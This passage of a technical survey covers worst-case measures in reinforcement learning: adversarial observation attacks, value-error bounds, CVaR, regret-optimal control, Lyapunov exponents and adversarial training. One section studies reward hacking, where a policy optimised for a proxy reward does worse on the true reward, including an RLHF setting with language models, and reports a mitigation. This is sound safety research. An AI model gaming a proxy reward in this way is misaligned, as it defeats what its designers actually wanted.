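J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ 2R/(1−β)² × average of D(s).

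J(π) is the ordinary return, and J(π_wc) is the return under the worst false observations. R is the largest absolute reward, and D(s) is the most that a false observation can change the policy's action probabilities in state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average is over states that the policy visits without an attack, so it can be estimated from training data.

The bound is a weak guarantee. With R = 1 and β = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000, while every return lies between −100 and 100. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the average of D is below 0.01. It is more useful as a guide to what training should reduce.

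The corresponding bounds for Radial and WocaR-RL are each method's penalty plus a multiple of the same average of D. This explains why adding SA-Reg to either method tends to help. The next table shows the lowest return under the 2,328 attackers described earlier.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
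| Radial | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| Radial with SA-Reg | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |

The same paper also changes how training sets the penalty's weight, which designers normally find by trial and error. The new methods instead set a limit on the loss under attack, as a fraction of the ordinary return. They raise the weight when the estimated loss exceeds this limit and lower it otherwise. Methods of this kind had the highest worst result on each robot, at 4,802, 1,487 and 4,644.

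Training aims for the specified fraction but can miss it, because it drops part of the bound and estimates the rest from samples. On Hopper, a policy trained with a tolerance of 20% lost 53% of its return under the strongest attacker. The paper reports six policies trained with such a tolerance, two for each robot, and five lost more than the tolerance allowed. Part of the excess may arise because training applies the tolerance to discounted return, while the tests measure total return over an episode.

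### The largest error in a value function

In reinforcement learning, "maximum error" can also mean the largest error in the learner's predictions, with no adversary involved. Many methods learn an *action value* Q(s, a), an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The *greedy policy* takes the action with the highest estimate.

Let Q* be the true action values, and suppose that Q is never wrong by more than ε. If the greedy policy picks action a although a* is best, then Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, a*), and so

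Q*(s, a) ≥ Q(s, a) − ε ≥ Q(s, a*) − ε ≥ Q*(s, a*) − 2ε.

Each choice therefore costs at most 2ε. The policy may make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted total is at most

2ε(1 + β + β² + …) = 2ε/(1−β).

For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.99, the limit is 20, which is a fifth of the highest possible return if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

This limit can be reached in a task with one state, where one action earns 1 per step and the other earns 0.8. Their true values are 100 and 99.8. Errors of 0.1 can make both estimates 99.9, so the greedy policy may choose the worse action forever and lose 0.2 per step, which adds up to 20.

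Q* is unknown during training, so practical methods reduce the *Bellman error*, the amount by which Q fails to satisfy the Bellman equation. If this error is at most ε everywhere, Q is within ε/(1−β) of both the optimal values and the values of its greedy policy, so the loss is again at most 2ε/(1−β).

All of this concerns performance without an attack. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) connect the largest value error to false observations. For example, suppose a corridor is 10 m long and a position sensor may be wrong by up to 10 cm. The learned values are exact except in 50 slivers, each 1 mm wide and 20 cm from the next, where an error makes the policy choose the wrong action. The slivers cover 0.5% of the corridor, so the average error is small and the policy does well in ordinary tests. But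 every position is within 10 cm of a sliver, so an adversary can cause a wrong action anywhere by shifting the sensor reading.

Li and colleagues prove that such a case exists however small the average error is, and that averaging the squares or any other finite power of the errors does not prevent it. Limiting the largest error does prevent it, because by the inequality above, the greedy policy can then go wrong only where the best action is better than the next best by no more than 2ε. This rules out slivers where one action is clearly best. In their one-dimensional example, the attackable region shrinks to an interval about twice as wide as the sensor error, around the point where the best action changes.

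They also prove that the ordinary optimal policy is the most robust one, so robustness need not reduce performance. This result assumes that the adversary only uses false states with the same best action as the true state. Li and colleagues argue that few states violate the assumption in complex tasks, and estimate that their share shrinks as the sensor error raised to the power of the number of state variables. This estimate seems too optimistic. If action values vary continuously and different actions are best in different regions, the regions are separated by a surface where the best actions are equally good, and the share of states near that surface shrinks only in proportion to the sensor error. A controller may also stay near the surface most of the time. For example, a drone that corrects left and right around its path is always close to the point where the best correction changes.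 A wrong action near the surface reduces the return only slightly, but the adversary can cause one at every step.

### Which maximum helps?

To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games and attacked them by changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range. The attack takes ten small gradient steps to make the agent's preferred action less likely. The methods in the first two rows of the table average the ordinary Bellman errors or their squares. The methods in the other rows first find the largest error that a permitted change to the image can cause at each recorded step, then combine these maxima in different ways.

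| What training reduces | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | −21 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Average squared error | −21 | 21.7 | 18.5 | 0 |
| Plain average of local maxima | 20.7 | 30.9 | 1,316 | 36,760 |
| Average weighted towards large local maxima | 21 | 33.2 | 1,357 | 48,230 |
| Largest local maximum in each batch | 21 | 31.5 | 1,289 | 24,540 |

All the entries are scores under attack. The agent trained on average error scored 43,795 on RoadRunner when it was not attacked, so ordinary tests did not show that an attack could reduce its score to zero.

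Most of the improvement in the table already appears with a plain average of the local maxima. The comparison therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Li and colleagues draw, which is to minimise the largest error over all states. The corridor example suggests that a search around each recorded state can find the slivers without a maximum over the whole corridor. If the error in each sliver is 1, the ordinary average is 0.005, but the average of the largest errors within 10 cm of each recorded state is 1. Using only the largest local maximum in each batch was worse than the plain average on RoadRunner, probably because it wastes most of the data.

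The protection also weakened under stronger attacks. On RoadRunner, the best version of the method scored 49,456 under changes of 1/255 but 28,588 under changes of 3/255, where Radial scored 42,162.

On four simulated robots, the corresponding method's worst return across six kinds of attack was higher than that of any other method tested. On HalfCheetah, its lowest return was 4,860, compared with 2,270 for WocaR-RL, the best earlier method. A separately trained WocaR-RL policy did far worse against the 2,328 attackers, so a larger search for attackers might also reduce the new method's lowest return.

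### Uncertain rewards

A policy can also fail because its reward is wrong. Designers often train on a *proxy*, a reward that only approximates what they want. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than an existing reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) takes the worst case over every true reward whose correlation with the proxy is r in the situations the reference policy visits.

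The formula for the worst case is easiest to understand if every reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The true reward then has the form

true reward = r × proxy + √(1−r²) × U,

where U has no correlation with the proxy. The adversary chooses U and makes it low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy. If m is the new policy's average proxy reward, its average true reward is at least

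r·m − √(1−r²) × √(χ² − m²).

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from those of the reference policy. Subtracting m² removes the part of this difference that follows the proxy, which the adversary can't exploit through U.

When r = 0.4, an aggressive policy with m = 1 and χ² = 5 has a worst-case reward of −1.43, far below the reference policy's 0. A gentler policy with m = 0.5 and χ² = 0.29 has a worst case of about +0.02. Its proxy score is half as high, but it can't do worse than the reference policy if the assumed r is correct. If m is positive, the bound also holds when the true correlation is higher than r, but it may fail when the correlation is lower.

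Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise this worst case in four main environments and a small grid world. In a traffic simulation, the proxy rewarded speed, while the true reward depended on commuting time. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out political costs. The third environment was blood sugar control. The fourth was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a language model on scores meant to reflect human preferences. In this environment, a language model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy scores, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward.

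The new policies had better worst-case rewards than ORPO, an earlier method that penalises the whole difference in visits, and remained competitive on the true reward. The new method was trained to maximise worst-case reward, so the worst-case comparison favours it. Part of the gain over ORPO came from estimating the difference in visits more accurately, since ORPO also improved when Liu and colleagues trained its estimator for longer.

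A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. The adversary then has fewer rewards to choose from, and the designer can see from its chosen weights which features a policy neglects. This version performed best when the features were right and worse when the true reward included features absent from training.

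The correlation is the weak point of the approach. Nobody can measure r while the true reward is hidden, so Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The correlation also doesn't limit rewards in situations that the reference policy never visits, so the worst case there is unbounded. The researchers left runs that entered such situations out of the worst-case figures and separately reported how often the policy entered them. A low frequency is reassuring only if the policy can't do serious harm in those few visits.

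### Infra-Bayesian agents

The uncertainty sets above do not specify how an agent should update its set as it learns. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a decision theory that addresses this. It combines ordinary probabilities with uncertainty for which no probabilities can be justified. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a first working agent for simple problems in which the state does not change.

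The agent keeps a finite list of evaluators. Each assigns a policy the value

λ × (expected return under one probability model) + b,

and the agent chooses the policy whose lowest value across the list is highest. Within an evaluator, it can average over several models as a Bayesian agent would. After an observation, the offset b keeps the value of outcomes that are no longer possible, so that the agent's later choices agree with the plan it would have made at the start. With only one evaluator, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one.

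In the main test, the agent repeatedly chose between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.7. In a risky world, the better arm also occasionally gave a catastrophic penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. When 99% of worlds were risky, it suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent that correctly put the probability of a risky world at 99% did equally well, but one that put it at 1% suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs.

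When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median loss relative to the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 per pull on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent must have chosen it about 99 times in a typical run. Pulling the safe arm gives no evidence about whether the other arm is a trap, so an agent that avoids the other arm to guard against the worst case may never learn that it isn't a trap.

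## Measures based on tails, regret and local sensitivity

A maximum depends on a single outcome. Suppose a drone makes ten flights in random wind, and its largest path error is 1 m on nine of them and 10 m on the other. The maximum is 10 m, and would still be 10 m if half the flights had gone that badly. The mean is 1.9 m, as it would be if every flight had an error of 1.9 m. Some measures fall between the maximum and the mean. Others compare a policy's cost with the lowest cost any controller could achieve, or measure how fast a tiny change in the state grows.

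### Conditional value at risk

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.2, it covers the worst two of the ten flights, so it equals (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 m. With α = 0.1 it equals the maximum, and with α = 1 it equals the mean.

CVaR is also a worst case of a particular kind. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use an equivalent definition called the *dual form*. They apply it to returns, where low values are bad. For an error X it becomes

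CVaR_α(X) = max over ξ of E[ξX], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

An adversary multiplies the probability of each flight by a weight ξ of its choice. In the example, each flight has a probability of 0.1, and α = 0.2 allows weights of up to 5. The adversary raises the probability of the flight with a 10 m error to 0.5 and leaves 0.5 for flights with a 1 m error, so the average error is again 5.5 m.

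The mean error therefore stays at or below 5.5 m in any new environment where no flight is more than five times as likely as before. This gives limited protection against model errors, because small changes compound over a flight. If every step of a 302-step flight becomes 1% more likely, the whole flight becomes more than 20 times as likely, which exceeds the limit for α = 0.05.

Like the χ² and KL sets described earlier, reweighting can't introduce a failure that the original environment rules out. Foffano and colleagues met a related problem when they trained a diffusion model (a generator that turns random noise into realistic data) to produce whole trajectories, steered it towards low returns, and trained policies on the results. When they changed the mass, friction or gravity of simulated robots, these policies usually did at least as well as those from six other methods, but in some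 tests returns dropped under extreme changes. The researchers suspect that the generator seldom produces the trajectories that matter under such changes, because its trajectories stay plausible under the training physics.

A designer can apply CVaR once to the total cost or again at every step, and the results can differ widely. Suppose each of ten steps independently costs 1 with probability 0.1. With α = 0.1, the CVaR of the total is 2.85. Applied at every step, CVaR gives 10, the same as the worst case, because the adversary can make the cost certain each time. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) uses the step-by-step version because it keeps decisions consistent over time.

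Han and colleagues also use one risk measure for chance and another for uncertainty about the model. Suppose a drone is equally likely to be sound or to have a faulty motor. A sound drone always has an error of 1 m, while a faulty one has an error of 10 m on one flight in five and 1 m on the rest. Across both kinds of drone, one flight in ten has an error of 10 m, so the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 5.5 m, as before. But a faulty drone is faulty on every flight, and the worst 20% of its flights all have an error of 10 m. Taking the worse half of the models first, and then the worst 20% of flights within that half, therefore gives 10 m.

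### A tail over episodes or over training runs

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) used CVaR to compare policies that defend simulated computer networks. They trained 25 policies for each reward function and tested each policy for 1,000 episodes. An episode's score is the average number of compromised machines per step, and the CVaR with α = 0.05 is the average score over the worst 50 episodes.

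In one simulator, with 13 machines, policies trained with a simple reward for keeping the network clean had a mean score of 1.29, slightly better than the 1.41 for policies trained with the simulator's standard reward. In the worst 5% of episodes, however, the simple reward led to an average of 3.11 compromised machines, compared with 2.02 for the standard reward. Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards of this kind give lower-risk policies, but their results support this only in the other simulator.

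A tail average, like a maximum, depends on which variable it is taken over. On the largest network, with 50 machines, the worst-5% average for the simple reward was only 7% above the mean (10.44 compared with 9.75). But when the order of the attacker's and defender's moves was random, the 25 policies averaged 26.98 compromised machines, while the best of them averaged 0.94. Most of the risk there came from variation between training runs, which a CVaR over each trained policy's episodes does not measure.

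### Success rates and the number of trials

The simplest alternative to a tail average is the share of trials that meet a set standard. In the opening example, 90% of flights stay within 2 m of the path. This measure suits a task with a clear limit, such as a wall 2 m from the path, but the share would still be 90% if the bad flight had strayed by 1,000 m.

A success rate and a CVaR can rank two systems in opposite orders. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested language models on retrieving and cleaning trade records from a deliberately unreliable service. Each model completed 50 runs, each scored from 0 to 1 by comparing the submitted records with the correct ones.

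| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| Share of runs scoring at least 0.9 | 72% | 60% |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Worst run | 0.00 | 0.787 |

GPT-5 reached 0.9 more often but failed completely at least once, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did very badly. The difference in success rates is six runs out of 50, which could easily be chance.

Tail estimates need many trials because most trials fall outside the tail. Suppose each flight has a 10% chance of a 10 m error and otherwise has a 1 m error, so that the true CVaR at α = 0.2 is 5.5 m. A tester who makes only ten flights has a 35% chance of seeing no 10 m errors, which gives an estimate of 1 m. There is a 39% chance of seeing exactly one, which gives 5.5 m, and a 26% chance of seeing two or more, which gives 10 m. With 1,000 flights, the estimate is typically within about 0.4 m of the true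 value.

A success rate is easier to bound. If n independent trials all succeed, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, showing that a policy succeeds at least 90% of the time takes 29 trials without a failure, showing 99% takes 299, and showing 99.9% takes 2,995. These results apply only to the conditions used in the trials.

CVaR at α = 0.05 averages the error over the worst 5% of flights, so a rare large error can have little effect on it even in a large sample. If a 1,000 m error happens once in 10,000 flights, it adds only about 2 m to the CVaR. A test of 1,000 flights would miss the error about 90% of the time.

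### Exponential cost

CVaR ignores everything outside the chosen tail. An *exponential* or *risk-sensitive* cost includes every outcome but gives much more weight to the bad ones. For errors x₁ to x_N, it is

R_θ = (1/θ) ln[ (1/N) Σ exp(θxᵢ) ],

where the *risk parameter* θ sets how fast the weight grows. For the ten flights, R_θ approaches the mean of 1.9 m as θ goes to zero. It is 2.4 m at θ = 0.1, 5.6 m at 0.5 and 7.7 m at 1, and it approaches the maximum of 10 m as θ grows without limit. The value of θ depends on the units, so θ = 1 per metre is a much stronger aversion to risk than θ = 1 per kilometre.

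Control theorists apply the same idea to the energy of the error in a loop disturbed by random noise. Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, use a cost that, with θ = 1/γ², amounts to

J_θ = (2/(θT)) ln E[ exp( (θ/2) Σ |e(t)|² ) ]

for a run of T steps, as T grows. Ten flights have a largest error, but Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so this cost can be infinite.

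For a single Gaussian disturbance w with variance 1 and an error e = gw, the probability density of w falls as exp(−w²/2), while the exponential in the cost grows as exp(θg²w²/2). The expectation is finite if θ < 1/g², because the density then falls faster than the exponential grows, and infinite otherwise.

In a linear loop, each frequency has its own gain |H|, and the long-run cost for one disturbance and one error signal is

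J_θ = −(1/θ) × average over all frequencies of ln(1 − θ|H|²).

The cost becomes infinite once θ exceeds one over the square of the loop's largest gain, called its H-infinity norm. The loop with impulse response 1, 1, −1 has a norm of √5, so its threshold is 1/5 = 0.2. The table compares this loop with the one whose error is always twice the disturbance.

| Risk parameter θ | Loop 1, 1, −1 | Loop e = 2w |
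|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.78 | 5.11 |
| 0.19 | 6.07 | 7.51 |
| 0.22 | infinite | 9.64 |
| 0.25 | infinite | infinite |

Near θ = 0, the cost is the square of the H2 norm, an average-case measure. The 1, 1, −1 loop ranks ahead until θ reaches 0.2. Above that, its cost is infinite and the ranking matches that of the H-infinity norm. A designer can therefore set θ to choose how much the worst frequency matters.

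David Jacobson connected exponential costs to games against an adversary in 1973. *Relations between H_∞ and risk sensitive controllers* (Glover and Doyle, 1988) linked these costs to the H-infinity norm. Many controllers can keep the norm below a given γ. Glover and Doyle showed that the risk-sensitive optimal controller is the one among them that maximises an *entropy integral*, which averages a logarithm like the one above over frequency. Cui and colleagues explain that the same controller is optimal in the game associated with the energy gain. By the small-gain theorem, the loop then tolerates model errors with a gain of up to 1/γ, which is about 0.316 for θ = 0.1.

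This link depends on the noise being Gaussian. If the disturbance has a fixed limit, the cost of a stable loop over any finite run is finite for every θ, so a finite cost does not bound the norm. Estimating the cost from trial runs is also unreliable, because a sample average is always finite, even when the true expectation is not. For e = gw, the variance of the sampled terms is infinite from θ = 1/(2g²), well below the threshold. In the 1, 1, −1 loop, an estimate from long runs is therefore unreliable above θ = 0.1, half the threshold.

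### Regret against a controller that knows the future

Some disturbances would cause a large error whatever the controller did. A policy chosen to minimize worst-case cost concentrates on these and may perform worse than necessary on easier ones. *Regret* removes the unavoidable part of a policy's cost by subtracting the cost of a *clairvoyant* controller, which knows the whole disturbance in advance and therefore has the lowest possible cost. Suppose the costs under two wind patterns of equal energy are as follows.

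| Controller | Erratic gusts | Slow swell |
|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant | 90 | 5 |
| Policy A | 100 | 60 |
| Policy B | 110 | 15 |

Policy A has the lower worst-case cost, 100 compared with 110, but Policy B has the lower worst-case regret. Policy A's regret is 10 in erratic gusts and 55 in a slow swell, while Policy B's is 20 and 10 respectively.

Sabag, Lale and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Optimal LQR Control*, look for the policy that minimises

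max over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of [ cost of the policy under w − cost of the clairvoyant controller under w ].

The cost is the sum of squared error and squared effort. Without the second term, this would be ordinary H-infinity control. For a linear system, the lowest possible regret has an explicit formula, whereas finding the lowest H-infinity norm requires testing a series of values. The best linear policy is also provably at least as good as any nonlinear one.

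*Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments* (2020) explains that the clairvoyant controller's command is the H2-optimal command plus a weighted sum of future disturbances. The regret-optimal controller replaces that sum with a weighted sum of past disturbances, because a real controller has no access to future ones.

Sabag and colleagues compared three kinds of controller on models of a helicopter, an aircraft and a chemical reactor. Each entry in the table gives the average cost under white noise, the worst-case cost for unit disturbance energy, and the worst-case regret. The aircraft figures are in thousands.

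| Controller minimises | Helicopter | Aircraft | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost (H2) | 1.09 / 311 / 221 | 16.1 / 2,720 / 1,400 | 262 / 14,600 / 12,600 |
| Worst-case cost (H-infinity) | 131 / 131 / 131 | 1,410 / 2,190 / 2,200 | 4,400 / 4,360 / 4,360 |
| Worst-case regret | 71.9 / 161 / 72.3 | 18.8 / 2,280 / 955 | 3,380 / 5,300 / 3,320 |

The regret-optimal controller's worst-case cost was within 23% of the optimum on all three models. Its average cost was within 17% of the optimum on the aircraft, but 13 times the optimum on the reactor and 66 times on the helicopter. The paper's conclusion that this controller generally comes close to both the best average and the best worst case is therefore fair only for the worst case. Anyone who expects mostly random noise on the reactor or helicopter would do much better with the H2 controller.

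Goel and Hassibi (2021), in *Regret-optimal Estimation and Control*, tested the approach on a simulated inverted pendulum, using a new linear model at every step. Under random noise, the H2 controller had the lowest cost, with the regret-optimal controller close behind. Under a sawtooth disturbance, the regret-optimal controller had the lowest cost, about a tenth of the H-infinity controller's. For two sine waves, its cost was about a hundredth of the H-infinity controller's. None of these disturbances was chosen as the worst case for any controller, so the tests show how well the controllers adapt to varied conditions but provide little evidence about their worst-case costs.

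A controller with low regret can still have a large error, because the clairvoyant controller it is compared with may also do badly. The controller's worst-case cost is at most the clairvoyant controller's worst-case cost plus its own worst-case regret. For the regret-optimal helicopter controller, this bound is 89.9 + 72.3 = 162.2, and the actual worst-case cost is 161.

Computing regret also requires the clairvoyant controller's cost. A formula gives this cost for a linear machine with a known model, but for a nonlinear machine, a tester has to search for the best commands after the fact. Stopping the search too early overstates the clairvoyant cost and so understates the policy's regret.

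Later papers extend the method. *Regret-Optimal Control under Partial Observability* (2023) includes sensor noise among the disturbances. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control in the Infinite-Horizon* (2023) points out that a regret-optimal controller may be too cautious when disturbances are random, which is consistent with the helicopter result. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) instead minimises the highest expected regret over a set of probability distributions, so the adversary chooses the distribution but not the individual disturbances.

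### Lipschitz constants

Another group of measures concerns small changes. A policy π has a *Lipschitz constant* L if

|π(s) − π(s′)| ≤ L|s − s′| for all observations s and s′.

If a policy has Lipschitz constant L, a sensor error of size δ changes the command by at most Lδ. For a policy that multiplies the state by a matrix, L is the matrix's largest singular value. For a neural network, multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a valid L, though it is often far too large. Neither calculation needs a simulator or a model of the machine.

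That convenience is also the measure's weakness, because stability depends on the machine as well. Take the machine

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

with the policy u = −kx, whose Lipschitz constant is k. Each step multiplies the state by 1.2 − k, so the loop is stable if k is between 0.2 and 2.2. A policy with k = 0.1 is very smooth but too weak, and the state grows by 10% per step. With k = 1.2, the policy is 12 times as sensitive and brings the state to zero in one step. The smoothest policy of all ignores its observations and lets the state grow by 20% per step.

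If the observation is one step old, the range changes again, and the loop is stable only for k between 0.2 and 1. The policy with k = 1.2 then produces oscillations that grow by about 10% per step, although its Lipschitz constant is unchanged.

A policy's Lipschitz constant L can help prove stability if the machine's own response is also bounded. Suppose one step multiplies the difference between two states by at most A, and a difference between two commands adds at most B times its size. The policy and machine together then multiply differences between states by at most A + BL per step. If A + BL is below 1, any two runs under the same disturbances converge. This requires A to be below 1, so the test works only for machines that would settle without control. It can't certify any policy for the machine above, where A is 1.2.

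### Lyapunov exponents

*Lyapunov exponents* measure the whole loop. Start two runs from almost the same state, with no difference in the disturbances, and let d(t) be the distance between them after t steps. For a very small starting distance, the largest exponent is

λ₁ = the limit of (1/t) ln[ d(t)/d(0) ] as t grows.

If the distance doubles at every step, λ₁ is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it shrinks by 1% per step, λ₁ is about −0.01.

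A system has one Lyapunov exponent for each state variable. If the largest is positive and their sum is negative, neighbouring runs separate exponentially while the volume of possible states shrinks. Such a system is *chaotic*, meaning that its runs stay within a limited region but become impossible to predict from an approximate starting state.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the exponents for seven simulated tasks without noise. They trained three policies per task with each of three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3). Dreamer V3 learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on runs it generates with that model. For each of 20 starting states, they displaced the state by 0.0001 units, followed the resulting difference for 1,000 steps, and rescaled it every ten steps to keep it small.

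On three simple tasks (moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging the pole up), SAC and TD3 gave negative Lyapunov exponents, while Dreamer V3 gave slightly positive ones. On four harder tasks (making a two-legged robot stand, walk or run, and making a "cheetah" run), all three algorithms produced chaotic control loops. The largest exponent was zero on every task when the controller did nothing, so the chaos came from the trained policies.

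The table gives the figures for Dreamer V3. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. The last column is for a modified version that penalises the spread between three imagined runs from the same state.

| Task | Average return | λ₁ | λ₁ with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 870 | 0.033 | −0.028 |
| Cart-pole balance | 979 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 781 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
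| Walker stand | 973 | 0.169 | 0.065 |
| Walker walk | 949 | 0.161 | 0.141 |
| Walker run | 646 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| Cheetah run | 738 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

An exponent of 0.161 doubles a small difference about every four steps, so a displacement of 0.0001 would take 57 steps to grow to 1. A walking policy trained with SAC behaved similarly. Tilting the robot's torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start led to visibly different runs after about 50 steps and very different total rewards.

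The exponent λ₁ also affects how smoothly the return depends on the policy. A small change grows by a factor of e^(λ₁) per step, while discounting multiplies its weight by β. If λ₁ is below −ln β, the weight shrinks faster than the change grows, and the return varies smoothly. Young and Pugeault cite a proof by Wang and colleagues that above this threshold the return is a fractal function of the policy's parameters. With β = 0.99 the threshold is about 0.01, and Dreamer V3's exponent exceeded it on all seven tasks. For the walking robot, making a parameter change 1,000 times smaller reduces the guaranteed limit on the change in return by a factor of only about 1.5.

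A chaotic policy can still have small errors. Dreamer V3 earned 973 out of 1,000 points on the standing task, where its Lyapunov exponent was highest. Its pole-balancing policy kept circling in a high-reward region without coming to rest. If the error signal is the distance from perfect balance, such a loop has an infinite energy gain because the error never dies out, even without a disturbance, but the largest error could still be small.

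A negative Lyapunov exponent doesn't guarantee small errors. The loop e(t) = 0.99e(t−1) + w(t) has an exponent of about −0.01 but a gain of 100, so its error can grow to 100 times the size of the disturbance w. The exponent also describes only the response to tiny changes, so a robot with a negative exponent may still fall after a large push.

The noise tests gave a similar result. Young and Pugeault added random errors to the observations on six of the tasks. The penalty on spread improved returns on four of them, including cart-pole swing-up, where the exponent had risen. On the standing task, the exponent fell by 61% but the return under noise stayed about the same. A lower exponent therefore did not reliably predict better performance under noise, although some of these results may be due to chance because there were only three policies per task.

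### Inputs and guarantees

The table sets these measures beside those from earlier sections.

| Measure | What it needs | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case gain | A set of disturbances and a certificate | A limit on the error for every disturbance in the set |
| Worst-case return | A set of models, observations or rewards | The lowest expected return over the set, if solved exactly |
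| ν-gap | Two linear systems | That a controller with a large enough margin on one also stabilises the other |
| CVaR | The distribution of outcomes | A limit on the mean when no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely |
| Success rate | Independent trials and a threshold | A minimum chance of success under the same conditions, at a stated confidence |
| Exponential cost | The noise distribution and θ | For a stable linear loop with Gaussian noise, a gain of at most 1/√θ if the cost is finite |
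| Worst-case regret | A model and a cost function | A limit on the extra cost compared with perfect foresight |
| Lipschitz constant | The policy alone | A limit on how far a sensor error can change one command |
| Lyapunov exponent | A simulator that can restart from chosen states | None from an estimate, which only indicates how fast tiny differences grow |

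## Training against disturbances, and how the results hold up in benchmarks

A designer can use any of these measures to evaluate a finished policy or train a policy to do well on it. For the energy gain, training starts from the game described earlier, in which an adversary tries to maximize the energy of the error minus γ² times the energy of the disturbance.

### Learning the disturbance game

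Morimoto and Doya (2000), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to play this game by trial and error. They added γ²|w|² to the ordinary reward, where w is the disturbance. The policy is trained to raise the total and the adversary to lower it, so the adversary gains from a disturbance only if it reduces the policy's ordinary reward by more than γ²|w|².

The policy, the adversary and a *critic* learn together. The critic predicts the total discounted score from each state. The policy and the adversary each add a little random noise to their outputs. When the score is higher than the critic predicted, the policy shifts its output towards the noise it just added, and the adversary shifts its output away from its own noise. When the score is lower, both shifts reverse.

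The first test was to balance a 1 kg pendulum of length 1 m. Near the upright position its motion is almost linear, and the Riccati equation, an algebraic equation, gives the exact solution of the game. With γ = 2, the learned policy and adversary came close to that solution. Learning started from a controller that already balanced the pendulum. The equation included discounting, so the agreement is for discounted energies.

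The second test was to swing the pendulum up from below. It used a γ of 0.22 and an ordinary reward of cos θ − 1 − 0.04u², where θ is the angle from upright and u is the motor's torque. An ordinary policy needed fewer swings than the robust one on the training pendulum. When Morimoto and Doya tripled the weight to 3 kg and raised the friction coefficient from 0.01 to 0.3, only the robust policy got the pendulum up.

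A short calculation suggests why. If the disturbance acts as a torque, their formulas imply that the worst disturbance always opposes the motor with 0.04/γ² = 83% of its strength. Tripling the pendulum's weight has a similar effect. Gravity accelerates it as before, but the motor accelerates it only a third as much, as if a disturbance had cancelled 67% of the torque. Apart from some extra friction, the heavier pendulum was therefore no worse than the disturbance the policy had trained against.

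The same ratio shows why γ cannot be too small. At γ = 0.2, the worst disturbance would cancel the motor's torque completely, so no policy could swing the pendulum up.

### A limit on force instead of a price on energy

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to neural network policies for simulated robots. In their method, RARL, the adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's reward. The adversary is not penalized for pushing, but the designer limits the force of each push and chooses where it acts, such as on the foot of a hopping robot.

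A force limit is easier to set than a penalty per unit of disturbance energy, because an engineer may know that no push on a robot will exceed 5 N but rarely knows what penalty is sensible. However, the designer loses the bound on the gain. Even a perfect solution under a force limit covers only pushes up to that limit, at the chosen points, and it bounds the expected return instead of the error. The adversary also isn't penalized for using more force, so it will push at full force for a tiny improvement in its score.

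Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Start both with random weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run the robot with both networks active and update the policy to raise its return, for a set number of rounds.
3. Hold the policy fixed and update the adversary to lower that return, again for a set number of rounds.
4. Go back to step 2.

The adversary has to keep learning, because a policy trained against a fixed adversary can learn to withstand only that adversary's pattern of pushes. Pinto and colleagues liken making the adversary stronger to computing CVaR over a smaller fraction of the worst runs. They warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an adversary strong enough to stop every attempt leaves the policy with nothing to learn from.

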